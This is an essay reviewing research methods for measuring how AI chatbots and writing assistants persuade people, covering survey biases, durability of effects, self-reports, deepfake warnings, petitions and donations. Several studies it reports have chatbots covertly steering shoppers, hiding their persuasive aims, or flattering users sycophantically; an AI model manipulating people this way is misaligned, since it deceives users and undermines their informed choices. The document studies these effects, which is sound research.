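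*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports a 2026 experiment with 1,500 people in which a chatbot argued for British policies on behalf of a campaign. Telling people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. This suggests that they weren't mainly trying to give the expected answer, since telling them made that answer plainer and should then have made the chatbot seem more persuasive. The result isn't decisive, because people might want to help a researcher and still resist a campaign.

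The traditional remedy is to conceal the study's purpose. Mummolo and Peterson describe an experiment on racial attitudes that the researcher presented as a study of "people and places in the news". Researchers studying a chatbot could say they are testing how pleasant it is to talk to, and hide the rating they care about among a dozen others. This deceives participants, so researchers need to tell them the truth afterwards.

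Another remedy is to create demand effects on purpose and measure how large they can get. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, do this by varying what participants believe the researchers want. Suppose the treatment group averages 54 when told that the researchers expect high ratings and 49 when told that they expect low ones, while the control group averages 45 and 41 after the same two messages. The smallest estimate of the treatment effect is then 49 − 45, or 4 points, and the largest is 54 − 41, or 13. If the deliberate hints are stronger than any the study gives by accident, the true effect lies between those two estimates. Across eleven standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, or under 4 points on the scale above.

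### Looking good and supporting one's side

People also adjust their answers towards what they think others will approve of, even when the researcher has no stake in them. Psychologists call this social desirability bias. *Social Desirability Bias in CATI, IVR, and Web Surveys* (Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau, 2008) compared graduates' answers with their university records and found that people admitted more embarrassing facts on a website than to a telephone interviewer. Most studies of AI persuasion already take place online, which helps reduce this bias.

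Random assignment helps too. If everyone overstates their support for refugees by 10 points, the overstatement cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. This doesn't work if the chatbot changes what seems respectable. A person who has just heard that only callous people oppose a refugee programme may report more support for it without feeling any differently.

Researchers can use a list experiment to measure views that people are reluctant to admit. One group sees three harmless statements and reports only how many it agrees with. A second group sees those three plus the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.6 and the second 1.9, about 30 per cent of people agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody has revealed their own answer. Researchers would do this in both the treatment and control groups and compare the two percentages to study an AI's influence. The estimates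 have a lot of random error because they include the variation in answers to the harmless statements.

A related problem is partisan cheerleading, where people answer factual questions in a way that supports their party. A voter may say unemployment rose under a president she dislikes because the answer feels like a vote against him. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans on such questions, and that also paying people to admit they did not know reduced it further. Many of the apparent disagreements were therefore not firm differences of belief.

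This affects how to interpret a study of a chatbot that campaigns for a candidate. If people are more willing afterwards to say that the candidate's opponent wrecked the economy, they may believe it, or they may be saying it only because they now support the candidate more strongly. Paying people for correct answers would help to distinguish these explanations, but only for claims that the researchers can check. It could also create a demand effect by encouraging people to give the answer they think the researchers will mark as correct.

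Rewarding honest answers is harder when people give a probability instead of a yes or no. Suppose a woman thinks a claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true. If researchers pay her £1 times her stated probability when the claim is true, and £1 times the remainder when it is false, they reward exaggeration, because she can expect 70p for saying she is certain the claim is true and 58p for honestly answering 70 per cent.

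A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which the honest answer earns the most on average. In the quadratic rule, a person who states a probability q receives

£1 × [1 − (1 − q)²] if the claim is true, and £1 × [1 − q²] if it is false.

Her expected payment is highest when her answer, q, equals her real belief, p. The same woman, who is 70% sure, can now expect 79 pence for answering 70, compared with 75 pence for answering 50 and 70 pence for answering 100.

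One weakness of the rule is that a small exaggeration costs only a few pence. Cautious people also have a reason to answer closer to 50, because this makes the two possible payments more equal. Economists designed a more elaborate version, the binarised scoring rule, which should remove that reason by rewarding people with chances of winning a prize.

In practice, elaborate payment rules can make answers worse. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, asked people about probabilities the researchers already knew, so they could see who was misreporting. People misreported more when they had full information about the payments, and their answers shifted towards the middle of the scale. This shift can hide persuasion. If a chatbot moves someone's belief from 50 to 80 but the payment rule leads them to report 70, the study will miss a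 third of the change. It is probably better to tell people that honest answers give them the best chance of the prize and let them look up the formula if they want it.

### Agreeing with anything and inventing opinions

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement is in front of them. *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions* (Hill and Roberts, 2023) found that this habit can raise the apparent number of believers by as much as half. If the AI doesn't change the habit, it cancels out when randomly assigned groups are compared. But a friendly chatbot might put people in a more agreeable mood, and if agreeing with the statement counts as being persuaded, the study will record that mood as persuasion.

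Asking the question both ways round helps separate a change in belief from a change in how readily people agree. Suppose people rate their agreement with "This sleeping tablet is safe" at 60 out of 100 and with "This sleeping tablet is dangerous" at 55. Reversing the second rating gives 45, so the average is 52.5. After talking to a chatbot, they rate the two statements at 70 and 65. The second rating now reverses to 35, and the average is still 52.5. People agree more readily, but they think the tablet is as safe as before. A study that used only the first statement would have reported a 10-point change.

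Reversed questions have their own problems, because readers miss the word "not" and two statements that look like opposites may be about different things. One of Argyle and colleagues' three immigration questions, on spending to secure the border, ran in the opposite direction to the other two. It was also the most weakly related to the overall attitude, perhaps because someone can want both a secure border and more immigration. Their study had another protection against a general drift towards agreement. GPT-4 argued against whatever position each person held, pushing some people up the scale and others down, so the drift could not be mistaken for persuasion in every case.

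People often give opinions on subjects they have never thought about. In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues reported that about a third of people gave an opinion on the "Public Affairs Act", a law that did not exist. Sliders may encourage this because they always have a midpoint to click on. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) studied Italians who talked to chatbots once a week, and found that their answers bunched at 0, 50 and 100. A 50 might mean that someone sees merit on both sides, or that they have no idea.

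If that person moves to 62 after hearing an AI's case, the AI has given them an opinion where they had none. That may matter a great deal in an election about unfamiliar issues, but it is different from changing a settled view. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the policy and 5.4 points among people who knew more. The difference is fairly small, so the results do not depend on people who started with no opinion.

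The simplest precaution is to let people say they don't know, then ask everyone else how sure they are. Certainty ratings separate some guesses from beliefs, but people overstate their certainty. Matthew Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, went back to people who had said they were completely certain of various false claims, and many changed their answers. Asking again after a few weeks is therefore a better test of whether an AI has implanted a firm false belief than a single certainty rating.

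### How long the change lasts

A follow-up weeks later can also help with demand effects, especially if participants don't connect it with the original study. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) presented their follow-up as unrelated to the first survey. In that first survey, 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that posed as a supporter of one of the two main parties. Participants whose chatbot posed as a supporter of the opposing party but agreed with them on an issue felt about 4 points warmer towards that party afterwards than those whose chatbot posed as a like-minded supporter of their own party.

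At least four weeks later, 82 per cent of participants took the second survey, and nearly all the differences between groups were no longer detectable. The warmth may have been real and then faded, or it may have been politeness that people had no reason to repeat in a survey about something else. To find out, researchers could randomly send half the participants a follow-up openly linked to the first survey and the other half one disguised as unrelated. If the effect persisted only in the linked version, politeness would be the likelier explanation.

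Changes in feelings towards political opponents seem to fade especially quickly. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), Democrats talked to a bot for five minutes, either about how Republicans see environmental policy or about cats and dogs. The first group then felt warmer towards Republicans than the second, but a week later most of the difference had gone, and the remaining effect was about 0.15 standard deviations.

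Changes in opinions about policy last longer. In the 2025 study of 707 political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after a month. In the comparison of AI with expert persuaders, researchers followed up with 2,782 participants after five to ten months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could easily be zero.

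The two studies used different models and policies, but together they suggest that persuasion fades quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If an effect lost 60 per cent of its remaining size every month, only 1 per cent would be left after five months, whereas the later study found that about a seventh remained.

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as people saying what researchers wanted to hear. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained, because few people would remember after ten months which way a stranger had wanted them to lean. It doesn't show whether the other 11 points were real changes of mind that people later forgot or reconsidered, or whether some of them were politeness all along.

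*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) also reports that about a third of an AI's effect on Americans' preferred presidential candidate lasted more than a month. The main evidence comes from a statistical model used to test whether the people who had changed most right after the conversation were still furthest from their starting point later. The result was 0.34, where 1 would mean that the change lasted in full and 0 that it vanished. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it does not rely on comparing the randomly assigned groups at follow-up.

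The method is flawed because people's ratings vary even when nobody persuades them. Someone whose real view is 50 might click 45 before the chat, 55 after it and 50 a month later. The model will count this as a 10-point change, half of which lasted. Suppose the AI has no effect at all, the first two ratings correlate at 0.95, and each correlates at 0.8 with the follow-up. If the ratings are equally spread out each time, the model still estimates the share that lasted as 0.8 ÷ (1 + 0.95), or 0.41. Lin and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, but the first two simulated ratings had no random error, so the test could not have revealed this problem.

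Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this. The remaining effect on candidate preference was then 26 per cent of the original and not statistically distinguishable from zero. As Lin and colleagues point out, the follow-up was smaller than the original experiment and the effect had shrunk, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect and doesn't establish how much of the persuasion lasted.

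A few studies report changes that hardly fade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, found that a conversation with GPT-4 lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about a fifth, and that the drop was just as large two months later. Changes in belief may last longer than changes in feeling when people remember the evidence behind them, but the experiment did not show that this was why the drop lasted. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025) reports that conversations with GPT-3.5 about free trade and legal markets in kidneys still had some effect after eighteen weeks, though by the seventh week only the conversations built around stories still had an effect.

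*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the most surprising result: the gap between a persuasive chatbot and a neutral one was slightly larger after two weeks (0.128 on the study's index of persuasion) than right after the conversation (0.107). But only about 50 people took part, and the later result was barely statistically significant after the researchers removed two outliers, so it carries little weight against the larger studies.

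Repeating a question can also make an effect seem to last. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) followed people in three countries for a week to see whether a chatbot had made them better at telling true claims from false ones. Some of the benefit seemed to last among Americans, but only because they did better on claims they had seen before, whichever group they had been in. Follow-up tests of discernment should therefore include new claims and a control group that has seen the old ones just as often.

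Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italians discuss climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about maths with the same AI in four weekly sessions. People's conviction in their original position stayed fairly stable from week to week, even though they often said that the AI had changed their opinion. This doesn't establish that repeated conversations barely change minds. People first rated their conviction after the first conversation, so the study couldn't detect any change during it, and no comparison group chatted about a neutral topic. The website also offered people ready-made replies for challenging the AI, which may have made them harder to persuade.

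## Asking people whether they were influenced

After each conversation, Carrillo and colleagues asked their Italian participants how strongly they held their original position and how much the AI had changed their opinion. The first question is about a belief and the second is about what caused it, though surveys often treat such questions as interchangeable. A man who now thinks a sleeping tablet is safe can usually say so. To say whether a chatbot convinced him, he has to remember what he thought before and work out what he would think now if he had never used it, which researchers need a control group to estimate.

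The participants who reported the most change tended to trust language models more and to be more agreeable and extraverted. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that such people are easier to persuade. But agreeable people who like chatbots may also be readier to say that a chatbot changed their mind, whether or not it did. (This explanation works less well for another of their findings, which is that people who enjoy thinking hard also reported more change.)

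### Writing assistants with a slant

The best-known evidence that people misjudge an AI's influence comes from studies of writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant that the researchers had secretly set up to favour one side.

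Afterwards, 45 per cent of people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction (d = 0.19). Few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent denied that the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced" when the suggestions matched their opinion, and 30 per cent when they didn't. When asked whether the assistant had inspired or changed their thinking, 34 per cent of people whose opinion the suggestions matched said yes, as did about 20 per cent of those whose opinion they didn't match.

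A rise from 35 to 45 per cent means that the assistant changed the answers of at least one person in ten, and perhaps not many more. If it was only one in ten, more people reported being influenced than actually were. These figures therefore don't show that most people were influenced without knowing it. To find out whether people can tell if they were influenced, researchers have to check whether those who report influence are the ones whose answers changed.

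Measuring how far someone's view has moved requires knowing what they thought beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask people beforehand, because stating an opinion might have committed them to it. Instead they asked people at the end to recall their earlier view, and found that the assistants had shifted these recollections too, by 0.14 standard deviations. This is probably one reason people underestimate how far they have moved. If the recalled and current ratings were about equally spread out, subtracting the recalled rating from the current one would have shown only about a third of the real effect.

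*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two further experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, with 2,582 people in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a smaller effect. In the second, the researchers recorded opinions weeks in advance, so they did not have to rely on participants' memory of them. Opinions on subjects such as fracking and the death penalty again moved towards the assistant's side, but not in the control group.

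According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Many may have been right, since an average shift of half a point could come from half the people moving one point each and the rest not moving. But in the first experiment, the shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions, and who therefore had an obvious reason to think the assistant hadn't affected them.

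*Reactive Writers* (2026) showed 19 people replays of their own AI-assisted writing sessions and asked what they had been doing. The writers had moved from coming up with ideas themselves to judging and developing the assistant's. This may explain why the assistant's influence is hard to notice, since someone who has weighed up a suggestion and built on it may well remember the result as their own thinking. The replays were a sensible choice because people can describe what they did at a particular moment more easily than they can explain why they hold an opinion.

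### Steering that shoppers missed

A shopping experiment gives firmer evidence of unnoticed influence, because more people were influenced than reported it. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and promoted them in different ways. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any steering and, if so, towards which books.

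| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Reported steering | Named books that were really sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | about 12% | 24.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | about 10% | 37.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68.0% |

(The two approximate figures come from dividing the study's overall detection scores by the accuracy of the people who reported steering.)

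Compared with the search engine, the persuasive chatbot changed the choices of at least 39% of people, but only 22% reported any steering. Even if everyone who reported it had been steered, about 17% of people were steered without noticing.

The people who did notice were usually right about which books were being promoted. Four-fifths of the books they named were sponsored, whereas guessing would have got about one-fifth right. In the search group, where the promotion had little or no effect, people who reported steering did hardly better than guessing. A specific report of being steered is therefore useful evidence when the steering is strong, but a lack of reports shows very little.

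### Rating the message instead of the effect

Researchers sometimes ask people how convincing a message seems without checking whether it changed anyone's view. Two of the AI-human comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled relied on such ratings. The ratings can replace a measure of belief change only if the messages people rate highly are also the ones that change their views, and experiments with deepfakes give reasons to doubt this. Those experiments measured credibility, which isn't quite the same as persuasiveness, but a researcher might easily use one as a stand-in for the other.

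In *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025), 802 Austrians each watched one of four versions of a clip of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. In the deepfake, she appears to say that Christian refugees from Ukraine are particularly welcome. Viewers rated its credibility at 2.37 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.78 for the genuine clip. Yet they agreed more strongly than viewers of the genuine clip that she wanted to give preference to Christian refugees (4.01 against 3.47), and they rated her integrity lower (3.54 against 4.06). Viewers of a cruder fake, spliced together from real recordings, also found it less credible than the genuine clip (3.28), but they agreed most strongly of all that she wanted to give Christians preference (4.25).

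The effect on belief was modest. The average viewer moved from mild disbelief to about the middle of the scale, and there was no effect for three other false statements about refugees and the European Union. Some viewers may have decided that the clip was fake but that the claim sounded like something she would say.

*Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 Americans and Dutch people. Deepfakes in which a Democratic politician said something implausible were rated less credible than one in which the politician said something plausible, but they did more damage to the politician's standing. Credibility ratings therefore would not have identified the most harmful video.

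### Influence that survives a warning

A clear warning that a video is fake ought to cancel its effect, since a video known to be fake is no evidence of what it shows. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, using an invented official, John Carter, who appears to admit to taking a bribe. In the first of three experiments, 75 people saw a deepfake of the confession after being warned that it was a deepfake. A control group of 100 saw a version in which slot-machine noise drowned out the confession.

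On a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), the warned group averaged 0.87 and the control group −0.40. Of the 75 people who saw the warning, 52 said afterwards that they thought the video was fake. These 52 also averaged 0.87, and 28 of them cited the video's content to explain their judgement, so those 28 were largely aware of its influence.

In the second experiment, the specific warning reduced the deepfake's effect, measured against the control group, by a little under two-thirds. People who saw the deepfake averaged 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 with the specific warning, while the control group averaged −0.29.

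The invented story makes these results hard to apply to real life. Participants knew almost nothing else about Carter. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, much as people watching a crime film can call the villain guilty while knowing the film is fiction. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out.

*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,250 British people each. Everyone read an account of a hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness blaming a local politician. A warning again reduced the video's effect on guilt ratings without removing it. In the second experiment, even combining a warning with information that the witness had fraud convictions only roughly halved the effect. But the warning described the content as "likely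 to be false", so participants could reasonably remain a little suspicious of the politician.

Studies differ on whether correcting a fake video repairs a politician's reputation. The fact-checks Petrova describes made viewers less likely to believe fake clips of the American politician Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma, but did not repair their reputations. The damage was worst among the politicians' own supporters and had largely faded by the end of the week. *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025), an experiment with 2,085 people, found that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced, and even eliminated, the damage from fake scandal videos. The studies used different accusations and fact-checks, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

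The evidence on assistants and chatbots is also mixed. In the second writing experiment, neither warning people about the slant beforehand nor telling them about it afterwards reduced the shift in their opinions. When Salvi and colleagues warned shoppers about the promotion and labelled the sponsored books, the share choosing one fell only from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. But disclosure did weaken the effect of the British campaign chatbot mentioned earlier. Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings need to appear alongside the suggestions. Consistent with this, Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, cite earlier research in which a warning at the moment of manipulation made people less likely to comply.

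Asking "Did you realise it was fake?" can't replace asking what people now believe. It is best to ask about the belief first, because a question about fakery or influence can give away the study's purpose. Jakesch and colleagues used this order. They also asked participants what the study was about, and only about 14 per cent mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. This is a good use of self-report, because people can't easily play along with a hypothesis that hasn't occurred to them.

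### Satisfaction, trust and complaints

Companies that run chatbots often have satisfaction scores, trust ratings and complaints, but no before-and-after measure of belief. A satisfaction score shows whether people liked using the product. In the book experiment, people rated every version of the chatbot above the search engine, including versions working for a sponsor. But they were no more confident that their book would suit them, and no more likely to expect to read it, than with the search engine.

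Flattery can also raise satisfaction. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had British volunteers talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for up to 12 minutes. The model was assigned to argue that feminism had gone too far, assigned to argue that it had not gone far enough, or given no position. Opinions moved towards whichever side the model was assigned, and moved in favour of feminism when it was assigned none. A second AI model then judged whether GPT-4o had been sycophantic, meaning that it reinforced the user's opinion or softened its disagreement until it posed no real challenge. Sycophancy was related to how people experienced the conversation but not to how far their opinions moved. Nearly all the conversations counted as sycophantic, leaving few others for comparison, so this is only weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't affect opinion change. The study still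 gives a reason not to assume that a pleasant conversation is harmless.

Trust ratings measure how willing people are to rely on a system, which can be very different from whether they should. Among people whose views matched the slant of the writing assistant, 84 per cent called it knowledgeable and expert. Even among those whose views went against the slant, only 15 per cent said it was not. Trust ratings are more useful alongside an independent check of accuracy. If a chatbot's answers get worse and trust stays the same, users probably aren't noticing the errors.

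Complaints need to be compared with a baseline, because some people report steering whatever the system does. About 12 per cent of the search group reported it, even though few if any of their choices had changed. With the chatbot that hid its intentions, this rose only to 14.6 per cent, while the share of people choosing sponsored books rose from 22.4 to 40.7 per cent, so a company tracking complaints would barely have noticed the difference. Complaints can also fall because a system hides its steering better. When the researchers told the persuasive chatbot to hide what it was doing, its effect on choices fell by about half, but the extra reports of steering fell by about three-quarters. Complaining takes more effort than ticking a box in a survey, so real complaints probably miss even more of the steering.

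Detailed complaints are still worth reading, since the shoppers who noticed strong steering could usually say which books the chatbot had pushed. People are also the best source on whether they felt pressured, whether they had agreed to a sales pitch and whether they object to it now. Salvi and colleagues came close to testing whether people object by letting them swap their book for a dollar, then offering the same choice again after revealing which books were sponsored. Among people who had used a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points in the search group. Only about a third of the chatbot users had kept the book at first, so roughly one in seven of those who kept it changed their minds. Some may have decided that the book wasn't for them, and others may have resented the sales pitch.

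## Observing what people do: petitions, donations and sharing

Actions are useful evidence because they usually require people to give something up. Someone who wants to please a researcher can easily move a slider from 40 to 60, but may hesitate to give away money. Salvi and colleagues offered shoppers a dollar in exchange for the book they had just chosen, which showed who would rather have the dollar without relying on what shoppers said about the book.

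Researchers use the word "behaviour" for things that cost very different amounts.

| What researchers record | Example | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| A stated intention | Saying one would share an article | Nothing |
| A click | Pressing a share button in a survey | A moment's effort |
| A signature | Signing a real petition | A name, an email address and some unwanted emails |
| Money | Giving part of a study bonus to charity | The amount given |
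| Conduct in ordinary life | Posting a story for one's friends to see | Whatever it normally costs, including what the friends think |

Stated intentions are self-reports, even when researchers class them as behavioural measures, and so are people's accounts of what they remember doing. *How life circumstances during public health crises affect people* aimed to use counts of behaviour instead of intentions, but the counts came from asking people in Shanghai how often they had shared messages that later turned out to be false. To answer accurately, people had to remember what they had shared and know which of it was false.

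### Choices that cost nothing

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn used some of the easiest measures to run in an experiment on environmental behaviour with 576 Americans. Some participants spoke for at least five minutes with an animated AI character, which was a beluga whale, a likeness of the activist Greta Thunberg, a likeness of the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. Others typed to a chatbot or had no conversation. Before and after, everyone chose one product from each of four pairs, such as two shampoos, where one had less packaging.

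People who had spoken to a character chose 0.4 to 0.6 more low-packaging products, out of four, than people who had no conversation. The typed chatbot made no detectable difference. But nobody bought anything, and the two products in each pair had the same price. None of the conversations detectably changed how much of a bonus people pledged to a climate cause, or how willing they were to share climate information. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn argue that choosing between pictures can rehearse choosing in a shop. That is plausible, but testing it would require real purchases.

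People who had no conversation still chose 0.57 more low-packaging products the second time, perhaps because repeating the task made its purpose obvious. That was more than half the increase among people who had spoken to a character.

Half the participants returned two months later, and those assigned to the whale still chose 0.66 more low-packaging products than the control group. But they could have had a second conversation with the whale in between, so the result doesn't show that the effect of one conversation lasted two months.

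### Signing a real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran two petition experiments, which collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, voting reform and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales, then exchanged messages with an AI for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the researchers had told the AI to get the person to sign without revealing that aim.

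After rating the petition again, participants could say they wanted to sign it. Those who said so could then open the petition page, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and click "Sign this petition". They could stop at any point, and the researchers counted only people who completed every step. The signatures went to the real petition.

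The AI raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The second experiment also used different instructions and some different petitions, so the larger effect doesn't show that AI became more persuasive in those six months.

These effects are large for a short conversation, and politeness is less likely to explain them than to explain a change in a rating. It is still a possible explanation, because participants knew they were in a study and the AI had made the wanted response obvious. Some may also have typed a false name, which the researchers could not have checked because they did not store the names. The other main limitation is that participants were paid to talk to the AI. A campaign would first have to persuade people to spend seven minutes with its chatbot, which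 Hackenburg and colleagues suspect is the harder task.

The first experiment also included three other actions.

| Action | What it cost | Increase over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Signing the petition | Name, email address and future emails | 12.8 percentage points |
| Leaving the money raised with the petition's organisation instead of moving it to another charity | Nothing | 11.3 percentage points |
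| Giving the organisation part of a bonus worth between 50p and £4 | The money | 8p on average |
| Clicking up to 100 times to earn the organisation 3p a click | Effort | 2.3 clicks, or about 7p |

The clicking result depended heavily on one petition, about child poverty. Without it, the increase could easily have been due to chance.

The second experiment does not fit the pattern of effects shrinking as actions take more effort or money. Signing rose by 19.7 points, while the share of people who directed a free 25p to the petition's organisation rose by only 6.1 points. The most likely reason is that the AI was trying to get people to sign. An AI will probably change the action it asks for more than a related one, even if the related action takes less effort or money. Researchers should therefore decide in advance which action they care about, because they could make the same chatbot look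 powerful or weak by switching to another afterwards.

### Whether attitudes and actions changed together

Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the conversations that most improved attitudes also produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was only 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. They conclude that findings about attitudes may be a poor guide to behaviour. A strong correlation would have let researchers keep using attitude scores as an easy substitute for measuring behaviour.

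The correlations alone are weak evidence for that. To see how uncertain a correlation r is, statisticians convert it to a quantity whose random error is easier to calculate:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)], with a standard error of 1 ÷ √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of conditions. When r is 0.05 and n is 15, z is 0.05 and its standard error is 0.29. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back to r gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.47 to 0.55. For the second experiment, which had only eight strategies, the interval runs from −0.60 to 0.79. Combining the two gives a correlation of about 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data are therefore evidence against a very close relationship but are compatible with a moderately useful one.

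Random error in the individual effects makes even this less certain. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so chance would typically move its signing rate by about 2 percentage points. If the true differences between conditions were only a few points, that much error could hide a real correlation.

The strategies in the second experiment did not differ much in their effects on signing either, which ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. Their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. The differences in signing were too large to be due to chance alone, but the worst strategy achieved about two-thirds as much as the best. With effects this similar, no measure could predict very accurately which strategy works best.

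Comparing instructions directly gives more convincing evidence. In the first experiment, telling the AI to provide facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Yet the two had almost the same effect on signing, at 12 and 13 points. In the second experiment, the factual strategy was among the best at improving attitudes but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points compared with about 20 for the other strategies. Roughly a thousand people were assigned to each strategy, so that gap is probably real.

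The most effective strategy for getting people to sign was letting the AI choose freely among all the techniques (23.7 points). Other effective strategies included getting people to plan when and how they would act (21.2) and leading them through a series of small commitments towards a pledge (20.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues also report that attitudes improved most in the conditions where participants felt they had learned most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. For signing, the correlations were −0.15 and −0.16. They take this as further evidence that information changes attitudes but does not drive behaviour. Part of the contrast may come from the fact that people rated their learning and their support in the same sitting, so someone generally impressed by the conversation might have rated both higher.

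The factual strategy also raised signing by 16 points, which suggests that information can influence action. But someone who chose the AI's instructions by their effect on attitudes would have picked one of the less effective ways to get signatures.

### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the difference between the two outcomes with political scientists' distinction between persuasion, which changes what people think, and mobilisation, which gets them to act on what they already think. This fits their finding that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among those who had. They counted people as supporters if they rated their agreement above 5 out of 7.

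An AI could then do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose that 200 people take part, half of them supporters, and that 30 supporters and 5 non-supporters would sign without talking to a chatbot. With a rousing chatbot, 60 supporters and 10 non-supporters sign, but nobody's opinion changes. With a factual chatbot, 50 supporters and 15 non-supporters sign, and the non-supporters as a group become noticeably more sympathetic. The rousing chatbot collects more signatures, 70 against 65, even though the factual one changes more minds.

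Supporters had less room to move up the scale, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that this did not explain the pattern. Still, they did not randomly assign people to be supporters, so supporters may be more willing to sign any petition for other reasons, such as being more politically active.

The number of signatures on a petition doesn't show whether an AI misled anyone who signed. A woman who already wants to protect old trees may sign because a chatbot reminded her to, without coming to believe anything false. Another may sign because the chatbot invented a statistic about how many trees the government plans to cut down. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to check what the chatbot claimed and ask the signers whether they believed it.

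An attitude score would miss the first woman, which would be a serious omission if the chatbot were recruiting people who already held an extreme view to act on it.

### Giving money

Hackenburg and colleagues ended their comparison of AI and expert persuaders with an experiment on real donations. They gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any or all of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked to an AI, a professional fundraiser or, in the control group, an AI that chatted about something else. The 18 fundraisers came from a British company that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which was instructed to explain what an individual donation would achieve.

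People gave 21.3p more than the control group after talking to the AI and 6.6p more after talking to a fundraiser. The difference between the two effects was 14.7p (95 per cent confidence interval 11.3p to 18.1p). Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is much less certain than the difference, because the fundraisers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p.

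Most of the AI's lead over the fundraisers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and donors gave about 13p more. Like the debaters, the fundraisers had to type, so the result may not apply to fundraising in person.

People may treat a £1 bonus they received minutes ago differently from money they have earned and budgeted for. But the experiment does show that the AI's advantage extended beyond ratings. The experiment also applied what the petition experiments had suggested about behaviour, because the AI focused on what a donation would do rather than on general facts about child poverty.

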